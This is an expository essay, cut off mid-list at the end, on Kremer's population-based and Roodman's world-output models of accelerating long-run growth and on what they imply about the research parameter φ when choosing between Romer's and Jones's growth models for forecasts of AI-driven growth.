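# Kremer's and Roodman's long-run growth models as evidence for choosing a growth model for AI forecasts

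## Two growth models and the mathematics of accelerating growth

Long-run growth models are equations for how population, technology and output have risen together over centuries or millennia. The main pattern they need to explain is acceleration. Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019, while humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took millennia, as Roodman observes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The economist Michael Kremer fitted a model of accelerating growth to a million years of population estimates in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and Roodman later fitted one to GWP. Both models rely on a feedback loop in which more people or output produce more ideas, and better ideas support more people and output.

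Does this long acceleration give any reason to prefer one growth model over another when forecasting growth with advanced AI? The two main candidates are the models of the economists Paul Romer and Charles Jones. In Romer's model, a constant research effort sustains constant growth (fully endogenous growth). In Jones's, lasting growth needs a growing research effort (semi-endogenous growth). The choice matters for AI because AI could "augment or even replace people as researchers", as Jones writes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. If AI multiplied the world's research effort and then held it at the new level, growth would stay faster permanently in Romer's model, but in Jones's it would speed up and then fall back.

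### Ideas and the people who find them

Both models start from the observation that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea, unlike a loaf of bread or an hour of labour, leaves it just as available to everyone else. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, gives the example of the Volkswagen Beetle, which engineers have to design only once, at great expense. A second factory with the same machines and number of workers then doubles the output of cars without any new design work. Doubling labour and machines while also improving the design therefore more than doubles output. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

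Nonrivalry also makes population important, because the cost of an invention is the same however many people use it, while a larger population contains more potential inventors. The relevant population is everyone whose inventions can reach a place, not just the people who live there. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but draws on technologies invented by at least as many.

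The idea production function turns this into an equation for how fast technology, A, improves:

dA/dt = g · p^ψ · A^φ

Here p is the number of people, or of researchers, and g is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent ψ (psi) sets how strongly the output of ideas rises with p. If ψ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. It could be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, or above 1 because people in large populations specialise and learn from more contacts. The exponent φ (phi) sets how existing technology affects research. Past discoveries make research more productive if φ is positive, and make new ideas harder to find if it is negative.

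Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = g · p^ψ / A^(1−φ)

The two models differ in the denominator. In Romer's case, φ = 1, so the denominator equals 1 and the growth rate is g · p^ψ. A constant number of researchers then produces constant growth forever, and if ψ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, the growth rate also rises by 1% a year and doubles about every 70 years. Jones considers this strongly at odds with the twentieth century, when population grew but growth rates did not rise to match. Kremer does not rule out φ = 1, because growth rates trend upward over the long run, and temporary factors or difficulty in measuring technology may explain why growth was steady in the post-war decades.

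Jones's case is any φ below 1. The denominator now rises as technology improves, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. For growth to hold steady, the numerator has to rise as fast as the denominator. If population grows at rate n, the numerator grows at ψn, and the denominator grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

steady growth rate of A = ψn / (1−φ)

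With φ = 0.5, ψ = 1 and population growth of 1% a year, technology improves by 1% / 0.5 = 2% a year. The formula contains the population's growth rate but not its size.

Two changes to this example show how Jones's model differs from Romer's. If population stops growing, technology in Romer's model keeps improving at whatever rate it had reached, while in Jones's the 2% growth rate decays to 1% after a century and 0.5% after three centuries. If population instead keeps growing at 1% but the number of researchers jumps tenfold, a growth rate of 2% jumps to 20% in both models. Under Romer's φ = 1 it then keeps rising as population grows, while under Jones's φ = 0.5 it slides back to 2%. In Jones's model the level of technology, A, still ends up 100 times as high as it would otherwise have been, but its long-run growth rate is unchanged.

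With a fixed population and φ just below 1, growth forecasts for the next few decades are almost the same as in Romer's model. If φ = 0.95, for example, growth takes 1,000 years to fall from 2% to 1%. Jones grants that models with φ = 1 should match the data reasonably well if the true value is close to 1.

Later fully endogenous models removed the effect of population size on growth by letting the number of products rise in exact proportion to population. Research effort per product, and therefore the growth rate, then does not depend on population size. Jones objects that this result fails if the proportion is not exact. Bond-Smith (2019), in *The Decades-Long Dispute over Scale Effects in the Theory of Economic Growth*, judges that the evidence supports these models even though the theoretical dispute continues.

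### Hyperbolic growth

So far population has come from outside the equation, growing at a rate that technology does nothing to change. Once better technology also supports more people, as in Kremer's model, growth can feed on itself. The simplest description of the result uses one quantity, y, which may be population or output:

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

The growth rate of y is s · y^B, where s is a constant and B is the scale exponent. If B = 0, the growth rate is s whatever the size of y, so growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises as y rises, and growth is hyperbolic.

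Exponential and hyperbolic growth differ partly in whether the members of a population affect each other. If an exponentially growing population splits into two isolated halves, each half keeps growing at the old rate. With hyperbolic growth and B = 1, each half would grow at half the old rate, because its members could no longer copy ideas from the other half.

Solving the equation is easier with y^(−B) than with y. As y grows, y^(−B) shrinks, and the equation makes it shrink by the same amount, sB, every year. A positive number that loses a fixed amount each year reaches zero at a definite date. Call that date T. At T, y^(−B) is zero and y is infinite. Before T,

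y = (sB(T−t))^(−1/B)

and putting this back into s · y^B gives

growth rate of y = 1 / (B(T−t))

The constant s has disappeared, so B and today's growth rate are enough to calculate how many years remain before the model reaches infinity. With B = 1 and growth of 1% a year, 0.01 = 1/(T−t), so 100 years remain. With B = 0.5, 200 years remain.

Growth is slow at first. With B = 1, y doubles in the first 50 years, whereas exponential growth at 1% would have raised it by 65%. It doubles again in the next 25 years, then in 12.5, and each later doubling takes half the time left before y becomes infinite. With B = 0.5, the first doubling takes about 59 years and the second about 41.

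Both values of B can be derived from the idea production function. If population rises in exact proportion to technology, p^ψ · A^φ is proportional to A^(ψ+φ), and the idea production function becomes the hyperbolic equation with B = ψ + φ − 1. With ψ = 1, Romer's φ = 1 gives B = 1, and a Jones model with φ = 0.5 gives B = 0.5. Both models can therefore produce accelerating growth when population rises with technology. From a starting growth rate of 1% a year, technology reaches infinity after one century in Romer's model and after two in the Jones model.

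### A forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, were the first to fit this curve to world population. They began with the logistic curve, on which crowding slows growth until a population levels off. That curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles, but they reasoned that humans might differ because humans communicate. A population whose members can form coalitions acts more like a single player in a game against nature, and extra members may make that player stronger. So they let the growth rate rise with population and used the data to estimate how steeply it rose.

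Von Foerster and colleagues used 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Their best fit had a B of about 1.01, with population reaching infinity in the year 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by only about 7%. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30, using the evidence available in their own times.

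The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which in 2026 was a Friday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that it was also von Foerster's birthday and calls the exact date a joke. Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his two co-authors chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it.

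The date on which the 1960 formula predicts an infinite population has now passed. For 1 July 2026, four and a half months before that date, the formula gives about 480 billion people, growing at some 270% a year. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for the same day as 8.30 billion, with growth of 0.83% for the year. The table compares the formula's mid-year values with the population figures in Kremer's data and, for 2026, the UN projection.

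| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Gibbs and Shendruk 2026) dates the formula's failure to the 1990s. That is right for the size of the population, but its growth rate fell behind sooner. Population grew by about 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula implied 1.6%. The two rates were equal in the 1970s, at about 1.9%, and by the 1980s population was growing by 1.8% while the formula required 2.4%. Because population was already above the formula's curve, the curve did not catch up until the 1990s, which made the formula seem accurate for a decade or more after growth had stopped accelerating. Population growth peaked in the 1960s at slightly over 2%. *Global population growth peaked six decades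 ago* (Ortiz-Ospina 2026) puts the peak in 1963, and *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) puts it in 1968.

Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with him, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* as a tongue-in-cheek way to press for action on population growth before the planet's limits forced it. Von Foerster's paper proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold births level with deaths, and estimated that this would mean cutting the average family to a little above two children. Global fertility has since fallen close to that level without one. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the UN's 2024 figures put it at 2.3 births per woman and project that population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

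The 1960 equation failed because the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates as societies grow richer, broke the link from a larger, more productive society to more births. The equation has a single variable and no separate term for ideas, so its failure is not evidence about φ. Romer's and Jones's models would both have gotten the date wrong too if they had assumed that people would keep having larger families as technology improved.

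## Kremer's evidence from population counts and isolated regions

Von Foerster's curve describes how population grew but does not explain why. Kremer derived the same curve from assumptions about technology, so his work can be used to examine what the population record implies about φ and ψ.

### From technology to people and back

Kremer's first assumption concerns production. Output Y depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land. With the amount of land set to 1,

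Y = A · p^α

Everyone shares the same land, so each extra person adds less output than the one before. The exponent α is therefore between 0 and 1. Income per person, A / p^(1−α), rises with technology A and falls with population p.

The second assumption is a Malthusian population, which grows until income per person falls back to a fixed level, ȳ. Setting A / p^(1−α) equal to ȳ and solving for p gives

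p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer puts land's share of output, 1−α, at about a third, so α is about 2/3 and the exponent, 1/(1−α), is about 3. A 10% improvement in technology then supports about 33% more people at the same income per person. In general, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

Kremer's third assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however large the population. In his simple model both ψ and φ are 1, so technology grows at the rate g · p. Putting the pieces together,

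growth rate of p = g · p / (1−α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. Population would instead grow exponentially if technology improved at a constant rate unrelated to population.

Some poor, populous countries, such as China and India, had low research productivity, which is a difficulty for Kremer's model. Kremer allows that poorer people may invent less. A sudden rise in population then adds potential inventors but makes each of them poorer. With α = 2/3, total invention falls only if a person's chance of inventing rises faster than the cube of income. The problem disappears in the long run, because in the model population grows in response to better technology and income per person stays at ȳ.

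### Population growth over a million years

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods between 1 million BC and 1990, comparing the population at the start of each period with its average growth rate over the period. In the best-fitting straight line, the annual growth rate rises by 0.524 percentage points for every extra billion people, with a standard error of 0.026. The line passes almost exactly through the origin, as the model predicts, and population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

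The table multiplies population by 0.524 and compares the result with recorded growth. The 2026 row uses the UN projection.

| Start of period | Population (billions) | Growth on Kremer's line (% a year) | Recorded growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.069 |
| AD 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1500 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
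| 1980 | 4.45 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 2026 | 8.30 | 4.3 | 0.83 |

The line is already too high for the 1980s and about five times too high for 2026. Kremer expected growth to fall below the line as incomes rose and birth rates fell. For 4000 BC, recorded growth was almost twenty times the line's value, but this error hardly affects the R² because both numbers are close to zero. The high R² therefore mostly reflects the last few centuries.

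Kremer also ran the regression with more weight on longer periods, over which chance fluctuations average out. The coefficient barely changed, at 0.504, but the R² fell to 0.62. Leaving out the data from before 200 BC gave a coefficient of 0.537. Three other sets of world population estimates, by Edward Deevey, Colin Clark and John Durand, gave coefficients of 0.522, 0.497 and 0.816. The relationship was also positive within Europe, China and India separately.

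By Kremer's calculations, average population growth rose before the industrial revolution, from less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC to 0.037% between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600. These long averages obscure a large slowdown. In the same data, growth fell from about 0.12% a year between 1000 BC and AD 1 to only 0.04% over the next thousand years, although population was more than three times as large in AD 1 as in 1000 BC.

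Even a close correlation would not show that larger populations caused the acceleration. Kremer acknowledges that a variable that rises exponentially with the calendar year can displace population in the regression. He replies that few obvious economic variables grew that way, and that his explanation follows from an existing theory of ideas.

### How reliable are the early figures?

Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 come mostly from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls their estimates for most countries before 1500 "little more than guesses". World totals are also uncertain. For 4000 BC, Kremer's main series has 7 million people and Deevey's has 86.5 million.

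Kremer argues that random errors in the population estimates would make his result look weaker. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth to the next date appears too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. He also points out that prehistoric growth rates were tiny, so even a large proportional error in them is small in absolute terms.

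Guinnane objects that the errors are not random. McEvedy and Jones defended their total for AD 1 partly by arguing that it fitted a smooth exponential curve, and they gave 35% of countries the same growth between AD 1 and 1000. Kremer has a good answer to the first problem, which is that filling gaps with an exponential curve would hide acceleration rather than create it, because the curve's growth rate is constant.

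His checks on other datasets are less reassuring. Guinnane notes that McEvedy and Jones drew on earlier work, including Clark's and Durand's, and that their world totals agree with previous estimates largely by construction. The long-run model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) is not an independent check on the figures either, because it uses Kremer's population levels.

Radiocarbon dates provide separate evidence on population growth, because larger populations leave more remains to date. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* puts long-term growth at 0.04% a year for most of the past 12,000 years, close to Kremer's average of 0.037% for 10,000 BC to AD 1. But it reports the same rate for societies turning to farming as for foragers living at the same time. In Kremer's data, population rose about fortyfold between 10,000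 BC and AD 1, so his model requires the growth rate to rise fortyfold too. A steady growth rate of 0.04% would support his average but not this acceleration.

### Regions that rising seas cut off

Kremer's second test compares regions with separate histories. At the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If all of these regions started with the same technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors, so they should have advanced faster and ended up more densely populated.

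The ranking of regions by technology in 1500 fits this prediction. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming and cities, and then Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania came fourth, because its people lacked Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so if land area made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. With Flinders Island as a fifth region, it would be 1 in 120.

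Kremer also predicted densities. If a region has land area T and starts with density d₀, the model gives its density after t years as

d(t) = 1 / (1/d₀ − g·t·T/(1−α))

He chose the value of g/(1−α) that gave the Old World its estimated density in 1500, then used it for the other regions.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Density in the model (people per km²) | Estimated density, c. 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
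| Old World | 84 | 4.85 (fitted) | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.056 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.031 | 0.018–0.074 |

The model correctly gives Australia and Tasmania similar densities despite their very different sizes, but its figure for the Americas is more than six times too low. Kremer shows that this figure depends heavily on the inputs. It rises to about 0.2 if the model starts with 10 million people in the world instead of 4 million and treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

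The fitted value of g/(1−α) is a bigger problem. It implies that growth rises by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the 0.524 in the time series. At that value, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500, when Kremer's world data show 0.25%. It would have become infinite about 73 years later. Kremer attributes part of the gap to the time series treating the world as a single unit. If the regional calculation does the same, and starts with 10 million people, the figure falls to 0.85. The regional comparison therefore supports the direction of Kremer's effect much better than its size.

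Land area may also have mattered for reasons other than population. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) use the number of wild species suited to domestication to explain why some places began farming earlier than others. If larger landmasses had more of these species, they could have developed faster even if extra people produced no extra ideas.

### Later tests of each half of the loop

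Kremer assumed, but did not test, that better technology made populations larger but not richer. Ashraf and Galor tested this across countries between AD 1 and 1500, using the time since a country's inhabitants took up farming as a measure of technology. In their main estimate for 1500, which covers 147 countries, a 1% longer history of farming is associated with a 1.09% higher population density. They found no significant effect on income per person.

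A Malthusian economy should produce this pattern, but the population figures again come from McEvedy and Jones. Guinnane argues that they often inferred a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. A country with a long history of farming might then have a high population in the data partly because McEvedy and Jones assumed that farming supported more people.

Anthropologists have tested the other half, the effect of population on technology, by counting tools and their parts. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing gear of ten island groups around the time of early European contact and found that groups with fewer people had simpler gear. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports a similar pattern among 40 small-scale food-producing groups, even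 after allowing for the risk that food supplies would fail.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) counted eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause. Only two, the studies of Oceania and of food-producing societies, supported an effect of population. Four of the other six found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk. Vaesen and colleagues also dispute that technology declined in Tasmania. Bone points are the only artifact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easier to make than the bark canoes and woven baskets Tasmanians produced later.

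Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the negative studies measured the wrong population. They argue that the relevant population is everyone who shares ideas, but the studies used census counts of neighbouring groups that traded and intermarried. One dataset treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations. For the same reason, Kremer does not expect Belgium's technology to depend on the number of Belgians. Henrich and colleagues add that several of the negative studies reused the same or very similar data.

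Their objection makes the island evidence more relevant to Kremer than the continental evidence, because the sea limits contact. To reconcile the results, Fogarty (2017) suggests that risk may drive tool development in general, while population size matters more where environments are alike, as on the Oceanian islands. Even there, better tools could have caused larger populations, since better fishing gear can feed more people. Kremer's regional test reduces this problem by comparing land areas, which technology did not determine.

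Laboratory experiments avoid the problem, but their results conflict. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups became better at tasks such as tying knots. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after learning from one, two or four earlier makers. Flight distances improved over successive generations only when participants learned from one maker. Groups this small are weak evidence about how a world of 5 million people differs from one of 500 million.

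These studies bear on whether ψ is above zero. They do not measure φ, the parameter that separates Romer's model from Jones's.

### Why the population record cannot identify φ

Kremer's simple model sets φ = 1, but his general model allows other values. In that version, technology grows at the rate g · p^ψ / A^(1−φ). Because a Malthusian population keeps A proportional to p^(1−α), p can replace A in the equation. The growth rate of population is then proportional to p^B, with

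B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

Kremer estimated B in four ways and got values from 0.91 to 1.43. He warns that they are imprecise and takes B to be roughly 1, though Roodman later found a lower value. With α = 2/3 and B = 1, every pair of values that satisfies ψ = 1 + (1−φ)/3 fits the population record equally well. Four examples are:

| φ | ψ | What the values mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Romer's case, as in Kremer's simple model |
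| 2/5 | 6/5 | Jones's case, with past discoveries helping research |
| −2 | 2 | Jones's case, with past discoveries making research harder |
| 4 | 0 | Population has no effect and technology accelerates by itself |

In a Malthusian economy, population and technology always rise together, so when growth speeds up, we cannot tell from the historical record whether the extra people or the extra technology caused it.

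Knowing ψ would narrow the range of possible values for φ but would not pin it down. If ψ is 1, φ could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.6, based on two standard errors either side of Kremer's weighted estimate for the full period (B = 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08). The range widens to about −0.3 to 2.9 if land's share is 0.1, a value Kremer also considers once capital enters the model.

Kremer uses modern growth to narrow the possible values of φ and ψ. If φ were 4 and ψ were 0, the growth rate of technology would rise with the cube of its level. Technology roughly doubled in the post-war decades, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not. The regional comparison also counts against these values, because larger regions would have had no advantage if ψ were 0.

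Kremer uses a similar argument against every φ above 1. In such a model, growth accelerates at an increasing rate even with a constant population. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, so by his reasoning it should have risen by more than 1.5 points again in the twentieth, to above 3.5%. It did not, so he concludes that φ is at most 1. With B at about 1, ψ must then be about 1 or higher.

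The steady growth of the post-war decades is also evidence against φ = 1, as Jones points out. Kremer still considers φ = 1 possible, partly because something other than ideas, such as a resource that people cannot share, may have become the main limit on growth.

He then calculates what φ would be if Jones's formula for steady growth, ψn/(1−φ), describes the modern economy. He assumes that total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technology, grows by 2% a year, and that population grows by 1% in the economies that do most of the research. This gives two equations:

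ψ / (1−φ) = 2

ψ − (1−φ)/3 = 1

The first makes ψ equal to 2(1−φ). Substituting that into the second gives (5/3)(1−φ) = 1, so φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5.

These values are not evidence for Jones's model over Romer's, because the steady-growth formula already assumes that φ is below 1. They also depend heavily on the modern growth figures. If TFP growth were 1% instead of 2%, the same population record would give φ = −1/2 and ψ = 3/2.

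## Roodman's fit to world output and the dispute over steady acceleration

World population stopped accelerating in the 1960s, but world output kept growing quickly. Roodman therefore fitted a model to gross world product (GWP), which he considers a better guide than population to a society's capacity to innovate. His June 2020 paper uses data through 2019.

### Shocks that feed into later growth

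Kremer's regression gives each period's growth a separate random error, but a shock in one period also affects later ones. If a plague cuts output in one decade, the next decade starts from a smaller economy, which also grows more slowly under hyperbolic growth. These effects compound, so outcomes after a century vary more than they would with separate errors. The same regression therefore cannot be right for both ten-year and hundred-year periods, and Kremer's data mix periods of very different lengths.

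Roodman replaces the regression with a random process in which shocks arrive continuously and change the path of later growth. Informally,

growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + chance

where Y is GWP. The first term is reinvestment. Society puts part of its output into the sources of future output, and if B is above 0, this adds more to the growth rate as output rises. The second, δ (delta), is depreciation, a fixed rate at which productive capacity wears out or disappears. The third is the random shocks. Every run of the model gives a different history. In some runs, growth takes off thousands of years earlier than it did in reality.

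Roodman tried Kremer's method and his own on simulated histories in which the true B was 0.55. The estimates from Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for Roodman's. The comparison favours Roodman's method because his own model generated the histories.

### Building a series back to 10,000 BC

GWP is population multiplied by income per person. Roodman's population figures before 1500 come from McEvedy and Jones, like most of Kremer's. Income per person comes mainly from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose world estimates cover AD 1, 1000, 1500 and later dates. For 10,000 BC, Roodman assumes $400 per person a year in 1990 prices, which is Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. With a population of 4 million, this gives a GWP of $1.6 billion.

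For years between the early dates in Maddison's data, Roodman assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. This is sometimes wrong. Incomes in Europe probably rose after the Black Death, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400.

From 10,000 BC to 1500, population in the series grows about 110-fold, while income per person grows only 56%. The early GWP figures therefore mostly reflect population, so Guinnane's objections to McEvedy and Jones apply to them too. Roodman's fit uses a better statistical method than Kremer's, but it is not independent evidence about the premodern world.

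### What the fit found

Roodman mildly prefers a fit that starts in 10,000 BC and uses one observation per decade after 1950, plus 2019. It gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Half of the simulated paths from 2019 reach infinity by 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. The table shows how the results change with the data.

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred fit | 0.55 | 2047 |
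| Annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Starting in 1 million BC | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Early output lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Early output raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Ending in 2000, with De Long's series | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Population instead of output | 0.56 | 2175 |

Annual figures lower B, perhaps because they include short booms followed by slowdowns, which make growth appear to fall as output rises. The economist Brad De Long estimated early incomes from population growth, and added a fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for new and better goods. The median date from his series has already passed. In Roodman's own series, adding the years from 2001 to 2019 moves the median date back by 16 years.

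Changing the early figures makes little difference. Roodman cut output in 10,000 BC by nearly two-thirds, then nearly tripled it, with smaller changes at later dates. But these tests move all the early figures in the same direction, so they do not show what happens if the figure for one important date is wrong and the figures around it are right.

In the preferred fit, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10^−69, assuming the equation is correct. Any realistic probability that the equation is wrong is far larger than that, so the figure is almost useless for estimating how likely an explosion is.

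### Where the model fails

To see how well the model predicts, Roodman refitted it using only the data before each date and simulated what should come next. If the model is right, actual output should fall randomly above and below the middle of the simulations. Instead, output was at the 95th percentile in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. All four observations since 1990 were low. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

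The preferred fit implies that an economy the size of the world's in 2019 should grow by about 7% a year, but GWP in Roodman's data grew by 2.9% that year. Growth had also been slowing, from an average of 4.8% a year between 1950 and 1973 to 3.3% between 1973 and 2019. The 2047 date therefore requires growth to more than double almost immediately. With the same B but the actual 2019 growth rate, GWP in the hyperbolic equation reaches infinity in the early 2080s.

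The fitted shocks are also too large for the modern economy. At 2019's level of output, their standard deviation is about 10 percentage points of growth a year, whereas actual annual growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. Shocks this large make slow recent growth look less unusual under the model than it otherwise would. Roodman acknowledges that the equation may include the wrong amount of randomness, because he chose the form of the shocks partly to make the equation solvable.

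### One long acceleration or a few jumps?

The surprisingly high output of 1820 could be due to chance during one long acceleration, or it could mark a one-time change in how economies grow. Garfinkel (2020) argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that a one-time change fits the evidence at least as well. He calls most premodern growth data extremely unreliable. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC trace to a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book.

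Whether Roodman's series shows growth accelerating after AD 1 depends on the output estimate for that one year. Gross world product grew by 0.039% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 and by 0.083% a year between AD 1 and 1500, so the growth rate seems to have doubled. But Roodman uses an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75% for AD 1. If output that year was 75% higher than the estimate, growth was about 0.045% a year in both periods.

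Roodman replied to Garfinkel that much of the critique tested the wrong value of B. Garfinkel had mostly asked whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which is B = 1, but any B above 0 produces hyperbolic growth. Between 10,000 BC and AD 1, B = 1 implies a fortyfold rise in the population growth rate, while Roodman's B of 0.56 for population implies only an eightfold rise.

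Garfinkel accepted this criticism, but the premodern data do not clearly pass the easier test either. When he fitted the equation to population up to 1700, the range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth. He used simpler error terms than Roodman's and gave the result little weight because the data are poor. Roodman granted that growth may have accelerated in episodes and that these may all be over.

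Roodman's formal test strongly rejects exponential growth at one constant rate for the whole 12,000 years. This does not settle the dispute, because Garfinkel's alternative is a low rate followed by a much higher one.

The data since 1500 are better, and they clearly show acceleration. In Roodman's series, GWP grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.4% between 1820 and 1913, and 3.8% between 1950 and 2019. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this gradual rise fits continuous acceleration much better than a few constant rates. A model with several rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Christiano adds that discarding the unreliable figures for AD 1 to 1500 removes evidence on both sides, because the slow growth of those centuries fits continuous acceleration poorly.

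Garfinkel answers that a change from farming to industry could take centuries and spread unevenly between countries, so it would look gradual in world totals. That seems right, so researchers cannot use the best data to choose between the two accounts. Older data could in principle help them choose, but are too poor.

Hanson (1998) had already worked out a version of the jumps in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. In his preferred model, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years, while the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years. Each new mode starts as a small part of the old economy and grows at its own faster rate until it dominates. The switch to farming was sharp because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. The switch to industry was slower because better farming freed workers for factories and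 industrial technology improved farming.

Hanson's model misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But it has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has at most three, so the better fit is weak evidence for it. Like Roodman's model, it also predicts faster growth than has occurred. Its doubling time of 6.3 years implies growth of almost 12% a year. Hanson explained the slower growth of the 1990s as the middle of a long transition, but output took 19 years to double after 2000.

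Even if past growth came in separate modes, it could accelerate again. Hanson calculates that if the next transition multiplies the growth rate as much as earlier ones did, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. He bases this estimate on three past transitions, the first of which was from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the long-run data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit to steady acceleration, and argues that explosive growth is possible this century under either account.

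More recent work on productivity suggests that growth may not be exponential even between jumps. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that TFP rises by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage, so the percentage growth rate falls slowly until the yearly amount increases, as it did around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence of additive growth across countries and time periods. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of the growth model.) These results concern TFP, not GWP, but they favour a few separate accelerations over a continuous one.

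### What B implies for φ

Roodman also converts B into a measure of how existing technology affects research. In a simplified version of his model, output is technology, A, multiplied by a combination of all other inputs, K, which includes people and capital:

Y = A · K

A fixed share of output goes into research:

dA/dt = s · A^(φ_A) · Y = s · A^(1+φ_A) · K

The exponent φ_A describes how the results of a given research budget change as technology improves. It differs from φ because the budget is a share of output, which rises with better technology. With people and capital held fixed, φ is therefore 1 + φ_A. Romer's φ = 1 corresponds to φ_A = 0, and Jones's case to any φ_A below 0.

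The link to B comes from the last stage before the model reaches infinity at date T, when every growth rate rises in proportion to 1/(T−t). A fixed share of output also goes into K, so K's growth rate is proportional to Y/K, which equals A. That means A rises as 1/(T−t). The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ_A) · K, so K has to rise as 1/(T−t)^(1−φ_A). Multiplying the two, Y rises as 1/(T−t)^(2−φ_A). In the hyperbolic equation this power is 1/B, which gives

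φ_A = 2 − 1/B

Roodman uses an approximation that gives nearly the same values when B is around 0.5:

φ_A ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

Roodman's preferred fit gives φ_A = 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18. This corresponds to φ = 1.2, about one standard error above Romer's case of φ = 1.

Jones has used a φ of 0.5 to simulate long-run growth, which would make B 0.40. Whether the fit counts against this version of Jones's model depends on whether the data after 1950 are annual or once a decade. A B of 0.40 is three standard errors below the preferred estimate, which uses data from once a decade, but within one standard error of the 0.43 that Roodman gets from annual postwar figures.

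The formula also requires several assumptions about the economy:

- All inputs are endogenous, which means that output feeds back into every input, people included. The demographic transition broke this link.
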